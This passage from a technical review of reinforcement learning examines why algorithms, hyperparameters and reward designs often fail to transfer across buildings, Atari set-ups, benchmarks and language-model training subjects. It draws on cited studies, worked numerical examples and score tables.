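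An engineer can't copy the best amount of variation from one robot to another. However, the tests behind this finding only moved policies between versions of the same simulator and used only the best training run for each setting, so they don't show how an ordinary run would do on a physical robot.

### Six thousand buildings

Heating and cooling should be a good case for transfer, because the same physics applies in every building. *Building2Building* tests this with 6,000 simulated buildings of six types, from houses to medium-sized offices. It scores each policy against a conventional controller that reacts to the current temperature. A score of 1 means the policy performs as well as that controller, and lower is better.

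One experiment trained a separate PPO policy for each of 100 houses, and also trained shared policies on many other houses. The separate policies did best by a substantial margin. A shared policy did better if it received facts about the house, such as its floor area and year of construction. The shared policies kept most houses near the right temperature but failed in a few.

Moving between types of building is harder, because a house has 2 controls and a medium-sized office has 36. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so engineers can't simply move it from a house to an office. A network that treats each room and each piece of equipment as a separate item avoids this problem. After training on shops, restaurants and two kinds of office, it adapted to 20 unfamiliar buildings of these types and beat the conventional controller in some of them.

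Technique transfer also gave mixed results. The researchers trained PPO from scratch on eight buildings of each type, using the same algorithm settings throughout. When the task was to hold a constant temperature regardless of energy use, PPO had a median score of 0.09 for houses in one of the two seasons tested and beat the conventional controller in all eight. In the other season, its median score was 3.23 and it beat the conventional controller in none. In shops, PPO lost all 16 comparisons. This may be partly because the researchers tuned the conventional controller for each building type and climate but did not retune PPO.

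The reward didn't carry over cleanly either, even though the researchers designed it to. With *Z* rooms or zones, it is

$$r=-\frac1Z\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\bigl(T_z-T_z^{\text{target}}\bigr)^2-w_E\,\frac{E}{\tau_E}$$

The first term penalises being too hot or too cold. The second penalises energy use, *E*, divided by τ_E, the conventional controller's typical energy use in that type of building and climate. This division should give the weight *w*_E roughly the same effect across building types and climates. But high weights led the policy for a small office to switch off the heating and cooling, while the average temperature error in a medium-sized office hardly changed.

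One possible reason is that buildings drift from the target temperature at different rates when the system is off, and dividing by normal energy use does not account for this. At a weight of 5, the penalty for normal energy use is 5 points per step. Switching everything off gives a smaller penalty as long as every zone stays within about 2.2°C of its target, because 2.2 squared is just under 5.

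## Settings, software and benchmarks that do not carry over

The PPO policies that lost to the conventional controller in every shop used the same algorithm settings as the ones that won in houses, and might have done better with other settings. A published score depends on the algorithm, its settings, the software that runs the tasks, and the tasks themselves, so the result may not hold if any of these changes.

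Standard settings differ widely between areas. Rainbow is a common algorithm for Atari video games and TD3 for simulated robots, and both learn to estimate the return of each action. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compared the settings that both algorithms have and found more differences than similarities. Both use a discount factor of 0.99, but TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, and Rainbow starts with 20,000 random steps while TD3 starts with 1,000.

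### One group of settings for six tasks

Researchers often tune an algorithm separately for each task and report the best result. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a stricter test, in which an algorithm has to use the same settings on every task. It has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm a few times on every task with every combination of settings.
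2. Convert the scores to a common scale, because different tasks score in different units.
3. Average the converted scores across tasks and pick the combination with the highest average.
4. Run the algorithm many more times on each task with that combination only.

The second step replaces a score *x* on task *E* with the share of all recorded results on that task that are lower:

$$\text{CDF}(x,E)=\frac{1}{|P_E|}\sum_{g\in P_E}\mathbf 1(g<x)$$

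*P*_E contains the results of every algorithm and every combination of settings on that task. If a quarter of them are below *x*, the converted score is 0.25.

Patterson and colleagues tested four algorithms on six small tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. One algorithm, a version of deep Q-learning, looked reliable when they tuned its settings for each task. When it used the same settings for all six tasks, it did worse than acting at random on two of them, Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

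An average can favour settings that fail badly on some tasks. Suppose one combination of settings has a converted score of 0.9 on four tasks and 0.1 on the other two, while another has 0.6 on all six. The first has the higher average, 0.63, so it is chosen in the third step.

The test is also lenient, because the settings were chosen using all six tasks, including the two on which the agent then failed. Someone entering a new application area has no results from it yet. To imitate this, Patterson and colleagues chose settings on two random tasks and then scored the algorithms on all six. The algorithms' ranking varied enormously depending on which two tasks they used, even with 100 runs for every combination. Researchers do something similar with Atari, where an early proposal was to tune on five games and report results on all 57.

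### How often a few runs give the wrong ranking

Tuning for each task also takes many more runs than researchers usually carry out. Patterson and colleagues ran each of four algorithms 250 times on every task with every combination of settings, which let them rank the algorithms with near certainty. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers, each of which tuned the four algorithms for one task and ranked them. The table shows how often the simulated papers got the ranking wrong.

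| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Averaging only a few runs can be misleading because the same algorithm can succeed in one run and fail completely in the next. On Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, about 70% of runs of the algorithm DQN with default settings scored around 20, and the other 30% scored around 250. The true average is therefore about 89. With three runs, there is a 34% chance that all three fail and the average is near 20, and a 22% chance that at least two succeed and the average is above 170. Trying dozens of combinations of settings makes this worse, since the one with the best average may have been lucky.

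Using one combination of settings for all six tasks reduces the problem, because each combination's average then draws on runs from every task. With three runs per task for choosing the settings and 250 for the final scores, all 10,000 simulated papers got the overall ranking right, though they were less reliable on individual tasks.

Patterson and colleagues also used their test on a disputed technique for helping a robot-control algorithm explore, which adds random noise whose successive values are related. Across 28 simulated control tasks with shared settings, this noise did no better overall than ordinary noise. It did better on 10 of them, so anyone who had tested only a few tasks could have reached either conclusion.

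### Settings that suit one game and not another

A larger study of individual settings, *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024), varied 12 kinds of setting for two relatives of Q-learning on 26 Atari games. It ran each version five times, for a total of about 108,000 training runs.

They wanted to know whether the best value of a setting stays the best when something else changes. For each value, they compared its highest and lowest rank across the conditions, treating values with overlapping results as tied. For a setting *H* with |*H*| possible values, the inconsistency score is

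$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{\max\operatorname{rank}(h)-\min\operatorname{rank}(h)}{|H|-1}$$

A score of 0 means the ranking never changes. If three values rank first, second and third in one game and in the reverse order in another, the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

The best values mostly carried over between the two closely related algorithms, but mostly not between short and long training, even with the same algorithm and games. The settings that most needed retuning included how often the algorithm updates its network and a small constant used mainly to prevent numerical errors in the optimiser.

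The best values were least consistent across games. The ranking of batch sizes (the number of stored steps an algorithm learns from at a time) in the game Kangaroo was roughly the reverse of the ranking in Gopher. The high inconsistency score across games is partly an effect of the measure, because the gap between highest and lowest rank can grow but not shrink as more conditions are compared, and there were 26 games but only two algorithms. This effect doesn't explain reversals between two particular games.

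Settings tuned for one length of training can make an algorithm perform poorly at another, as an example from Obando-Ceron and colleagues shows. Rainbow's settings were chosen for runs of 200 million screen frames. In 2019, researchers introduced a benchmark with only 400,000 frames and reported that their new method, SimPLe, beat Rainbow on it. Another group then adjusted Rainbow's settings for the shorter runs and beat SimPLe without changing the algorithm, which showed that the first comparison had tested Rainbow's settings as much as its design.

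Settings also interact, so tuning them one at a time may not work. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) estimated how much each setting affected four algorithms' results in unfamiliar robot environments. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most, and its effect depended on the clipping limit. The learning rate and discount factor had fairly similar effects across three of the four algorithms, which gives engineers some idea of where to start.

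### One Atari game, several tasks

Two teams that train the same algorithm with the same settings on the same Atari game may still be training on different tasks. Pablo Samuel Castro, who also worked on the 108,000-run study, explains in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that most researchers access Atari games through software libraries, which change a game's states, actions, rewards or ending conditions before the agent sees it.

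One change is *frame skipping*. The agent usually picks an action once every four frames (five in the original benchmark), and the software repeats that action in between. This changes how much distant rewards count, because discounting applies per decision, not per frame. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 400 frames away keeps 37% of its value if the agent decides every four frames, 45% if every five, and only 2% if every frame. The software also gives the agent its last four observations together, since a single picture of a ball does not show which way it is moving. Changing either the frame skip or the number of observations had a large effect on DQN's scores in Castro's tests.

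*Reward clipping* changes the goal more directly. Some Atari games give points in ones and others in thousands, which makes it hard to find one learning rate that works for all of them. DQN's developers therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, and this became standard. A reward of 1,000 then counts the same as a reward of 1. Suppose an agent has time to collect either ten coins worth 1 point each or one treasure worth 1,000. After clipping, the coins are worth 10 in total and the treasure is worth 1. The best policy for the clipped reward therefore takes the coins and scores 990 fewer points in the game than if it had taken the treasure.

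Clipping does more harm when an engineer carries it over to another area without noticing. When the delivery robot is one metre from the desk, delivering the parcel is worth 10.2, slightly more than the 9.95 for stepping back and forth for ever. If the engineer reuses Atari software that clips each reward to at most 1, delivering is worth only 1. Stepping back and forth is still worth 9.95, because the 0.2 reward for each metre is too small to be clipped. The best policy then never delivers the parcel, even though the engineer's reward function looks the same as before.

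Software can also end a run when the player loses a life, instead of when the game is over. Imagine an agent with one life to spare. If it survives for another 100 decisions, it will collect 5 points and then lose the life anyway. The new life starts beside an easy 20 points. These are the discounted values of its two options at a discount factor of 0.99:

| | Lose the life now | Survive and collect the 5 points first |
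|---|---|---|
| Run continues after a lost life | 20 | 9.2 |
| Run ends at a lost life | 0 | 1.8 |

If the run continues after a lost life, the best policy sacrifices the life to reach the 20 points sooner, even though surviving would give a full game score of 25 and dying only 20. Ending the run at a lost life happens to correct this. In another game, it could do harm by preventing an agent from giving up a life for a large bonus.

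Castro found that ending an episode when the agent loses a life can considerably change DQN's reported performance. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL do this by default, but Gymnasium and Dopamine do not. A researcher who switches libraries without checking this setting may attribute the resulting change in performance to the algorithm.

### Choosing the games chooses the winner

Rainbow combines DQN with six later improvements. Castro trained both algorithms five times per Atari game and compared their average scores over several selections of games. The ranking changed dramatically with the selection, although one would expect Rainbow to win every comparison. Researchers often use only some of the games to save computing time, and different papers use different ones.

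These findings support his broader argument that the pursuit of scores makes techniques harder to transfer. Researchers use Atari games to develop methods for other problems, so they need to know why a method works and what it depends on. But a paper is easier to publish if it reports a higher score than earlier papers did. Researchers therefore have more reason to tune for a benchmark, and to switch to another when gains become hard to find, than to study how an existing method behaves. As a result, an engineer with a new problem can see which methods scored highest but can't tell which of them will suit that problem.

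Castro proposes that researchers tune on one group of games and compare algorithms on another, report each game separately, and state exactly how the software turns a game into a Markov decision process. He also notes that most, if not all, successful applications of reinforcement learning needed a team of specialists.

His experiments show that scores depend heavily on the set-up, but they don't test whether less competition would make techniques transfer better. The need for specialists may have other causes, such as delays, safety limits and a shortage of data. Competition may encourage generality if the prize goes to one algorithm that does well on many benchmarks without retuning.

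### DreamerV3 and the size of rewards

Several groups have built algorithms that work across many tasks, and these are the best evidence that success does not always depend on one particular set-up. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DreamerV3 algorithm did well on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next, what reward it will receive and whether the run will continue. Two other networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates returns, train on short sequences generated by the world model instead of on the real task.

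Much of DreamerV3's design deals with differences in reward scale, a problem that Atari researchers solved by clipping rewards. If a network learns to predict rewards by reducing its squared error, a reward of 1,000 can cause a correction 1,000 times as large as a reward of 1. A learning rate that suits one task is then far too high or too low for another. DreamerV3 reduces these differences but keeps the two rewards distinct.

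It first compresses large numbers with a function called *symlog*:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

DreamerV3 applies the symlog function directly to numerical observations, such as the speed of a robot's joints. The function turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.91 and -1,000 into -6.91.

For rewards and returns, it uses the inverse function to set fixed values that are close together near zero and increasingly far apart away from it. The network predicts a probability for each value, and its prediction is the average of the values weighted by those probabilities. If two neighbouring values are 402 and 1,096, the training target for a reward of 1,000 puts a weight of 0.86 on 1,096 and 0.14 on 402, which gives an average of about 1,000. The size of the correction depends on how far the predicted probabilities are from these weights, not on the size of the reward.

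The last step concerns the network that chooses actions. It receives a small fixed bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. If returns are in the thousands, this bonus is negligible, and if they are tiny, the bonus drowns them out. DreamerV3 therefore measures the spread *S* between the 5th and 95th percentile of recent returns, smooths it over time, and divides each action's advantage by it:

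$$\hat A=\frac{R-v}{\max(1,S)}$$

*R* is the estimated return after the action and *v* is the return the network expected. If *R* exceeds *v* by 5 when returns range from 0 to 10, the result is 0.5, the same as if it exceeds *v* by 5,000 when returns range from 0 to 10,000. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme returns from shrinking the other values.

When the spread is below 1, DreamerV3 does not rescale the advantage. Rewards may be so rare at that stage that the differences are mostly noise, and magnifying them would stop the agent from exploring. The size of a reward can therefore still matter. If an engineer gives the delivery robot a reward of 0.01 per delivery instead of 10, the spread might never rise above 1, and the exploration bonus would then have much more influence.

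Hafner and colleagues found that removing any one of these techniques lowered average performance, although each was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. The most important technique balances how much detail the world model keeps against how predictable its internal description is. Earlier versions had to adjust this balance to the complexity of the images.

An imbalance remains because the world model has to learn both images and rewards, and images contain far more numbers. *HarmonyDream* (2023) found that on a visually complex robot benchmark, DreamerV3's training error was about a hundred times smaller for rewards than for images, so the reward had little influence on what the model learned. The paper proposes adjusting the balance between the two errors during training and reports that this improves DreamerV3.

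### Results on eight benchmarks

DreamerV3 matched or beat most of the specialised algorithms with which Hafner and colleagues compared it:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 200 million frames | 57 | Beat the specialised algorithms, including Rainbow |
| Atari games, 400,000 frames | 26 | Beat all but one, which also restarted levels early |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | Beat the specialised algorithms |
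| DMLab, 3D mazes and puzzles | 30 | Beat algorithms that had ten times as much data |
| Simulated bodies, from joint readings | 20 | Matched the best |
| Simulated bodies, from images | 20 | Beat the specialised algorithms |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tests | 23 | Beat the specialised algorithms |
| Minecraft, finding a diamond | 1 | The only algorithm tested that found one |

It also beat PPO on every benchmark. PPO used the same settings throughout, chosen to work well across all the benchmarks. The task count includes repeats because the shorter Atari benchmark uses games from the longer one, and the two benchmarks with simulated bodies contain the same 20 tasks. Without the repeats, there are 147 tasks.

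Average scores also hide large differences between games. In an earlier version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), DreamerV3 beat the specialised algorithm MuZero on Atari overall. It scored 802,698 to MuZero's 8,945 in Chopper Command, but 10,977 to MuZero's 56,835 in Alien. MuZero would have come out ahead if the comparison had used only Alien, Assault, Asterix and Beam Rider.

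Minecraft comes closest to a test of the default settings in a new area, because training took so long that Hafner and colleagues used them without tuning. To get a diamond, a player must gather materials and make a series of tools, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end the agents found one in only 0.4% of games.

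Hafner and colleagues' "single configuration" did vary somewhat between benchmarks. They changed the *replay ratio*, the number of stored steps the algorithm trains on for each new step it collects, to fit the amount of data each benchmark allowed. In the 2023 version, it ranged from 32 for Minecraft to 1,024 for BSuite, and tasks with simulated bodies used a smaller network. More training per step generally improved performance, so the ratio is mainly a choice about how much computation to use. But it is closely related to how often an algorithm updates its network, which Obando-Ceron and colleagues found was among the settings that most needed retuning when the amount of data changed.

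They concluded that no single group of settings will ever perform well in every environment. DreamerV3 doesn't quite refute this, because their study tested two Q-learning algorithms without DreamerV3's method of handling different scales and asked which settings were best for each game. DreamerV3 can beat its rivals with one configuration and still perform worse than it could with separate tuning.

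### Other general-purpose algorithms

TD-MPC2, which Hamed and colleagues tested on randomised simulators, also uses the same settings for many tasks. It handles only continuous actions, such as motor forces, and borrows DreamerV3's way of normalising returns. Hafner and colleagues found that its performance on image tasks depended crucially on altering the images and stacking several frames together, which its software did but its paper did not mention. Someone who rebuilt TD-MPC2 from the paper alone would have got worse results on those tasks. Training took 8 days from images and 1.3 days from joint readings.

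Fujimoto and colleagues wanted the same generality with less computation. Their algorithm, MR.Q, converts every state and action into a list of numbers in a common format, whether the input is an image or a set of joint angles. It learns this conversion by predicting the next state, the reward and the end of the run. A form of Q-learning then uses only these numbers, so the same settings can serve very different tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that a world model helps mainly through the description of the state it produces, so MR.Q doesn't plan or practise on imagined sequences. Using the same settings for 118 tasks from four benchmarks, MR.Q was competitive with both specialised and general algorithms, and it ran much faster than the general ones that learn a world model.

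More recent methods still need some tuning. *One for All* (2026) aims to generalise across domains with a network that adapts to a task from examples in its input, without retraining. Its domains share most settings, but some parameters differ. One group of these worked well in several domains, although the paper warns that they may need adjustment elsewhere. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) applies DreamerV3 outside its original benchmarks, and its subtitle lists hyperparameter tuning alongside performance.

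### What the benchmarks supplied

DreamerV3's eight benchmarks are games, simulated bodies and small test problems. In all of them, a failed run wastes only computing time, and the agent can restart immediately. None requires the algorithm to learn from old hospital records, stay within safety limits during training, or keep users from leaving. The results are good evidence that an algorithm can move between simulators with little tuning, but much weaker evidence that it can move from a simulator to a hospital.

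The benchmarks also supplied the rewards. In Minecraft, the agent earned 1 for each of 12 milestone items, from a log to a diamond. The organisers of an earlier competition had worked out that list, which gives the agent a lot of guidance on how to proceed. Hafner and colleagues added 0.01 for each heart of health regained and subtracted 0.01 for each heart lost, without checking whether this helped.

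Hafner and colleagues also had to change the Minecraft task. The competition's software ended a run as soon as the agent broke the diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond, so many successful runs earned no reward for it. They removed that rule and made blocks break faster. Breaking a block normally means holding a button for hundreds of steps, which an untrained agent choosing among 25 actions would do by chance about once in 10⁵⁶⁰ attempts. DreamerV3 needed no tuning for Minecraft, but people who understood both the game and reinforcement learning had to adapt the task first.

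An algorithm that works with rewards of any size could still make reward design easier. An engineer would have less reason to keep changing the reward values until training works, which is one way rewards become overfitted to an algorithm. The experiments didn't measure this, because they kept each benchmark's reward fixed.

Rescaling rewards does not fix a reward function that ranks outcomes wrongly. The CARLA driving reward gives a higher return for crashing halfway through a route than for staying parked, and dividing both returns by the same positive number does not change their order.

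## Language models: what is rewarded, and whether gains carry over to other subjects

Developers of language models have to construct a reward for each subject they train on, because written answers do not come with a score as games and simulators usually do. The table shows the main methods.

| Reward | What the expert supplies | How it becomes a number | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier for mathematics | A problem and its correct answer | A program extracts the final answer and gives 1 if it matches, otherwise 0 | A correct answer in an unexpected form gets 0, and a lucky guess gets 1 |
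| Verifier for code | A set of tests | Software runs the program and gives 1 if it passes every test | A program that fails on untested inputs gets 1 |
| Rubric | A weighted list of what a good answer contains | Another language model checks each item, and software adds up the points | Mentioning an item earns points even where it does not help |
| Reward model | Choices between pairs of answers | A network trained on those choices scores the whole answer | Features that often accompany good answers, such as length, earn too much |

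Even a verifier for mathematics has to do more than match text, because 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six subjects for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, and used a symbolic program to recognise such equivalents. Correct answers to science questions can vary in wording, so a small language model judged whether each one agreed with the reference.

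The reference answers can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues had a weaker and a stronger model attempt each problem 16 times. They discarded problems that the stronger model never solved or that the weaker model solved more often than the stronger one. Problems of the second kind often had an incorrect reference answer, which they suspect the weaker model had memorised from its earlier training.

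### Scoring a medical answer with a rubric

Many questions in medicine and law have no single correct answer to check against. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists rubrics among the methods researchers use to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code.

Suppose a physician writes this rubric for replies to someone with chest pain:

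| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance if the pain is severe or lasting | 5 |
| Asks which medicines they take | 2 |
| Explains what might cause the pain | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 1 |

The reward is the number of points divided by 10. Suppose a person writes that they have had crushing pain for twenty minutes. A two-sentence reply that tells them to call an ambulance gets 5 points for the advice and 1 for plain language, a reward of 0.6. Adding a paragraph about possible causes and a question about medicines raises the reward to 1.0. The longer reply is no better for this person, and may be worse if they stop to answer the question. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance still gets 0.5, almost as much as the short reply's 0.6.

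Each item is sensible, and the physician probably had in mind a patient with time to talk. Training makes the problem worse once the model mentions the ambulance in every answer. Algorithms such as GRPO update the model using differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so only the other items then affect what it learns. The rubric also has no item penalizing dangerous advice, so a reply could recommend a harmful drug and still earn full marks.

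The physician could subtract points for harmful advice, or give a reward of 0 to any reply that doesn't mention an ambulance when the pain is severe. A lawyer writing a rubric for contract advice must also decide which omissions a reply's other merits can't make up for.

### Combining rewards for software

Programs raise this question too, because they should be secure, fast and readable as well as correct. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and classifies their rewards by source, by granularity (how much of the output each reward covers) and by aggregation (how designers combine several rewards into one).

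The best source of reward depends on what engineers can check. They can run a complete program against tests. Code completion often produces fragments that can't run, so engineers reward similarity to a reference or use other proxies for correctness. For code search, they reward ranking relevant code near the top of the results. A reward method for writing programs may therefore have no direct equivalent in a related task.

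Similarity to a reference is a risky substitute for running the code. If a security repair only changes "<" to "<=", the unrepaired program differs from the reference by a single character and gets a very high similarity score.

Masud and colleagues recommend giving rewards at the finest level of detail at which the feedback is reliable. Tests usually judge a whole program, so the learner gets little information about which line was wrong. Where a compiler can verify intermediate steps, designers can reward each step.

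Designers most often combine rewards in a fixed weighted sum. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 and similarity to a reference solution earns up to 2. A program that fails the tests but is 90% similar gets 1.8, more than the 1.4 for a program that passes but is only 20% similar. Masud and colleagues advise designers to use correctness as a gate, so that other rewards count only if the program works. The failing program then gets 0 and the working one keeps its 1.4. One method in their review, Posterior-GRPO, rewards a model's reasoning only when the resulting program passes its tests.

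A reward design can also fail to transfer from one kind of logic puzzle to another. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on two kinds separately, which tests whether the technique transfers. In Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, where the solver works out who is lying, a reward of 1 for a fully correct solution and 0 otherwise gave the best results. In grid puzzles from the Logic Puzzle Baron collection, training with that reward collapsed, and rewards that gave credit for each correct cell worked better.

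The grid puzzles are harder, and the model rarely filled in every cell correctly. Li and colleagues' algorithm compares five answers to each puzzle. If only fully correct answers score and each answer has a 1% chance of being fully correct, all five get 0 about 95% of the time, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Partial credit scores an answer with twelve correct cells higher than one with nine. In the easier puzzles, partial credit only added noise.

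### Training on one subject and testing on another

Most research on whether gains carry over between subjects tests policy transfer. Li and colleagues studied it with mathematics, code and puzzles, starting from the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not yet learned to follow instructions. These are its average scores in per cent:

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
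| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |

Training on either mathematics or puzzles improved performance on the other. But Li and colleagues trained six models only on mathematics, three of them starting from an instruction-following version, and all six did worse on code than before. The size of the loss depended on the training data. Training only on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, cut the average code score from 67.5% to 29.6%. Training on all three subjects gave the best overall average, 56.6%, although the puzzle score was lower than with puzzles alone.

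Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, found more consistent gains. Their library generates over 100 types of problem, and they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time. Scores improved on 13 of 16 tests in other categories. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Scores fell on the other three tests, two of which used grid-pattern puzzles, by less than 2.5 percentage points each.

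Skill at using a tool may also carry over to other subjects. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a code interpreter on mathematics problems only. It scored 73.6% on questions from many subjects, compared with 60.4% for a standard Qwen2.5-7B without the tool. The standard model scored 52.3% when given the interpreter without this training.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported much less encouraging results. It compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning, on 16 tests that included medicine, law and finance. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points in the others.

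The averages depend heavily on a few models. Two models trained with the same method, Absolute Zero, gained 30 and 25 points in the subject they were trained on, while eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own training subjects. Without the two Absolute Zero models, the average change is about −0.2 points in the subjects the models were trained on and −3.7 in the others. Outside their training subject, the smaller Absolute Zero model lost 23 points and the larger gained 24.

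Hu and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 problems from one subject at a time. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, contrary to Li and colleagues' results, but worsened it on medicine, law and finance. The model trained on questions from those and other knowledge-based subjects improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of question it was trained on.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on other subjects, but scores in logic, predicting a program's output, and reading tables rose mainly after training on the same subject. Training on all six together did about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better.

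### Separating the prompts from the reward

Comparisons between subjects usually change both the prompts and the reward. Developers train on mathematics with a verifier and on conversation with a reward model, so either change could explain a difference between the resulting models. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*.

Every run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, using PPO with nearly identical settings. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from several subjects (mostly science and engineering) or ordinary chat requests. For both the mathematics and the web prompts, one run used a verifier and another used a reward model that never saw the correct answers. Chat requests have no correct answer to check, so training on them used only the reward model.

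| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
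| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The chat columns show how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred the tested model's answers over those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figure is corrected for answer length.

Gains transferred better from chat to mathematics and code than from mathematics to chat. Training on chat improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, but 24% concerned technology and computing, so the prompts were somewhat related to the code tests. Training on mathematics with a verifier also improved chat, but its gain on AlpacaEval was only about half that from training on chat. Both results are further examples of policy transfer.

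The effect of the choice of reward depended on the prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts, but 12.7 with web questions. A chat user would notice little difference between two correct solutions to a competition problem, while answers to a broader question can also differ in clarity and completeness.

The experiment also includes a small test of technique transfer. Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics using a reward model built from people's preferences, and it worked nearly as well as a verifier. They suggest that the reward model had learned to recognise some features of correct reasoning. A verifier can't be reused for chat in the same way without reference answers, so these runs don't show how a checkable reward would do on chat prompts.

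Training on 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and code, bringing the model to 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. The model's AlpacaEval score kept rising, from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 61.2% with 5,000. The larger sets also meant more training steps, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more data from that of more training.

Developers who want both kinds of gain can train on a mix of mathematics and chat prompts. With half of each and one reward model scoring both, the trained model reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. Using a verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score to 81.0% but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 46.5%. In that second run, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. Another divisor would have changed the balance between the two subjects,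 so the second pair of scores partly reflects that choice.

The order of training also affected the scores. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat gave the highest MATH500 score, 83.2%. When chat came first, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

A reward model that favours length could in principle explain the chat results. The chat-trained model's typical AlpacaEval answer was 729 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with about 435 for models trained with a verifier. But on Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model still led the model trained on mathematics with a verifier, 77.0% to 62.8%, after a correction for length and formatting. With a different judge, its AlpacaEval lead over that model shrank from 31 points to 13.

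Small differences in the table mean little. When Yin and colleagues repeated one mixed run with a different random seed, most scores moved by up to 2.1 points. The 0.6-point gap between chat and mathematics training on MATH500 is well within that range.

### What the model could already do

Cheng and colleagues think that training on other subjects improves Qwen2.5's results in mathematics, code and science because the model had already been trained on so much material from those three fields. If so, reinforcement learning mostly makes the model use its existing knowledge more reliably.

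One test gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. On AIME competition problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so it could already find those solutions, but less often. On zebra puzzles, where the solver combines clues to work out who lives in which house, the trained model solved problems that the untrained one did not. The larger model differed on AIME, where training helped at every number of attempts.

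The quick gains in mathematics that Yin and colleagues reported fit the same explanation. It would also partly explain why studies disagree, since test scores in familiar subjects can improve after almost any training.

Results also depend on the model family. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of similar size on their mathematics tasks. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1. When Hu and colleagues trained on mathematics, a small model based on Qwen lost 1.8 points in other subjects, while Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.4.

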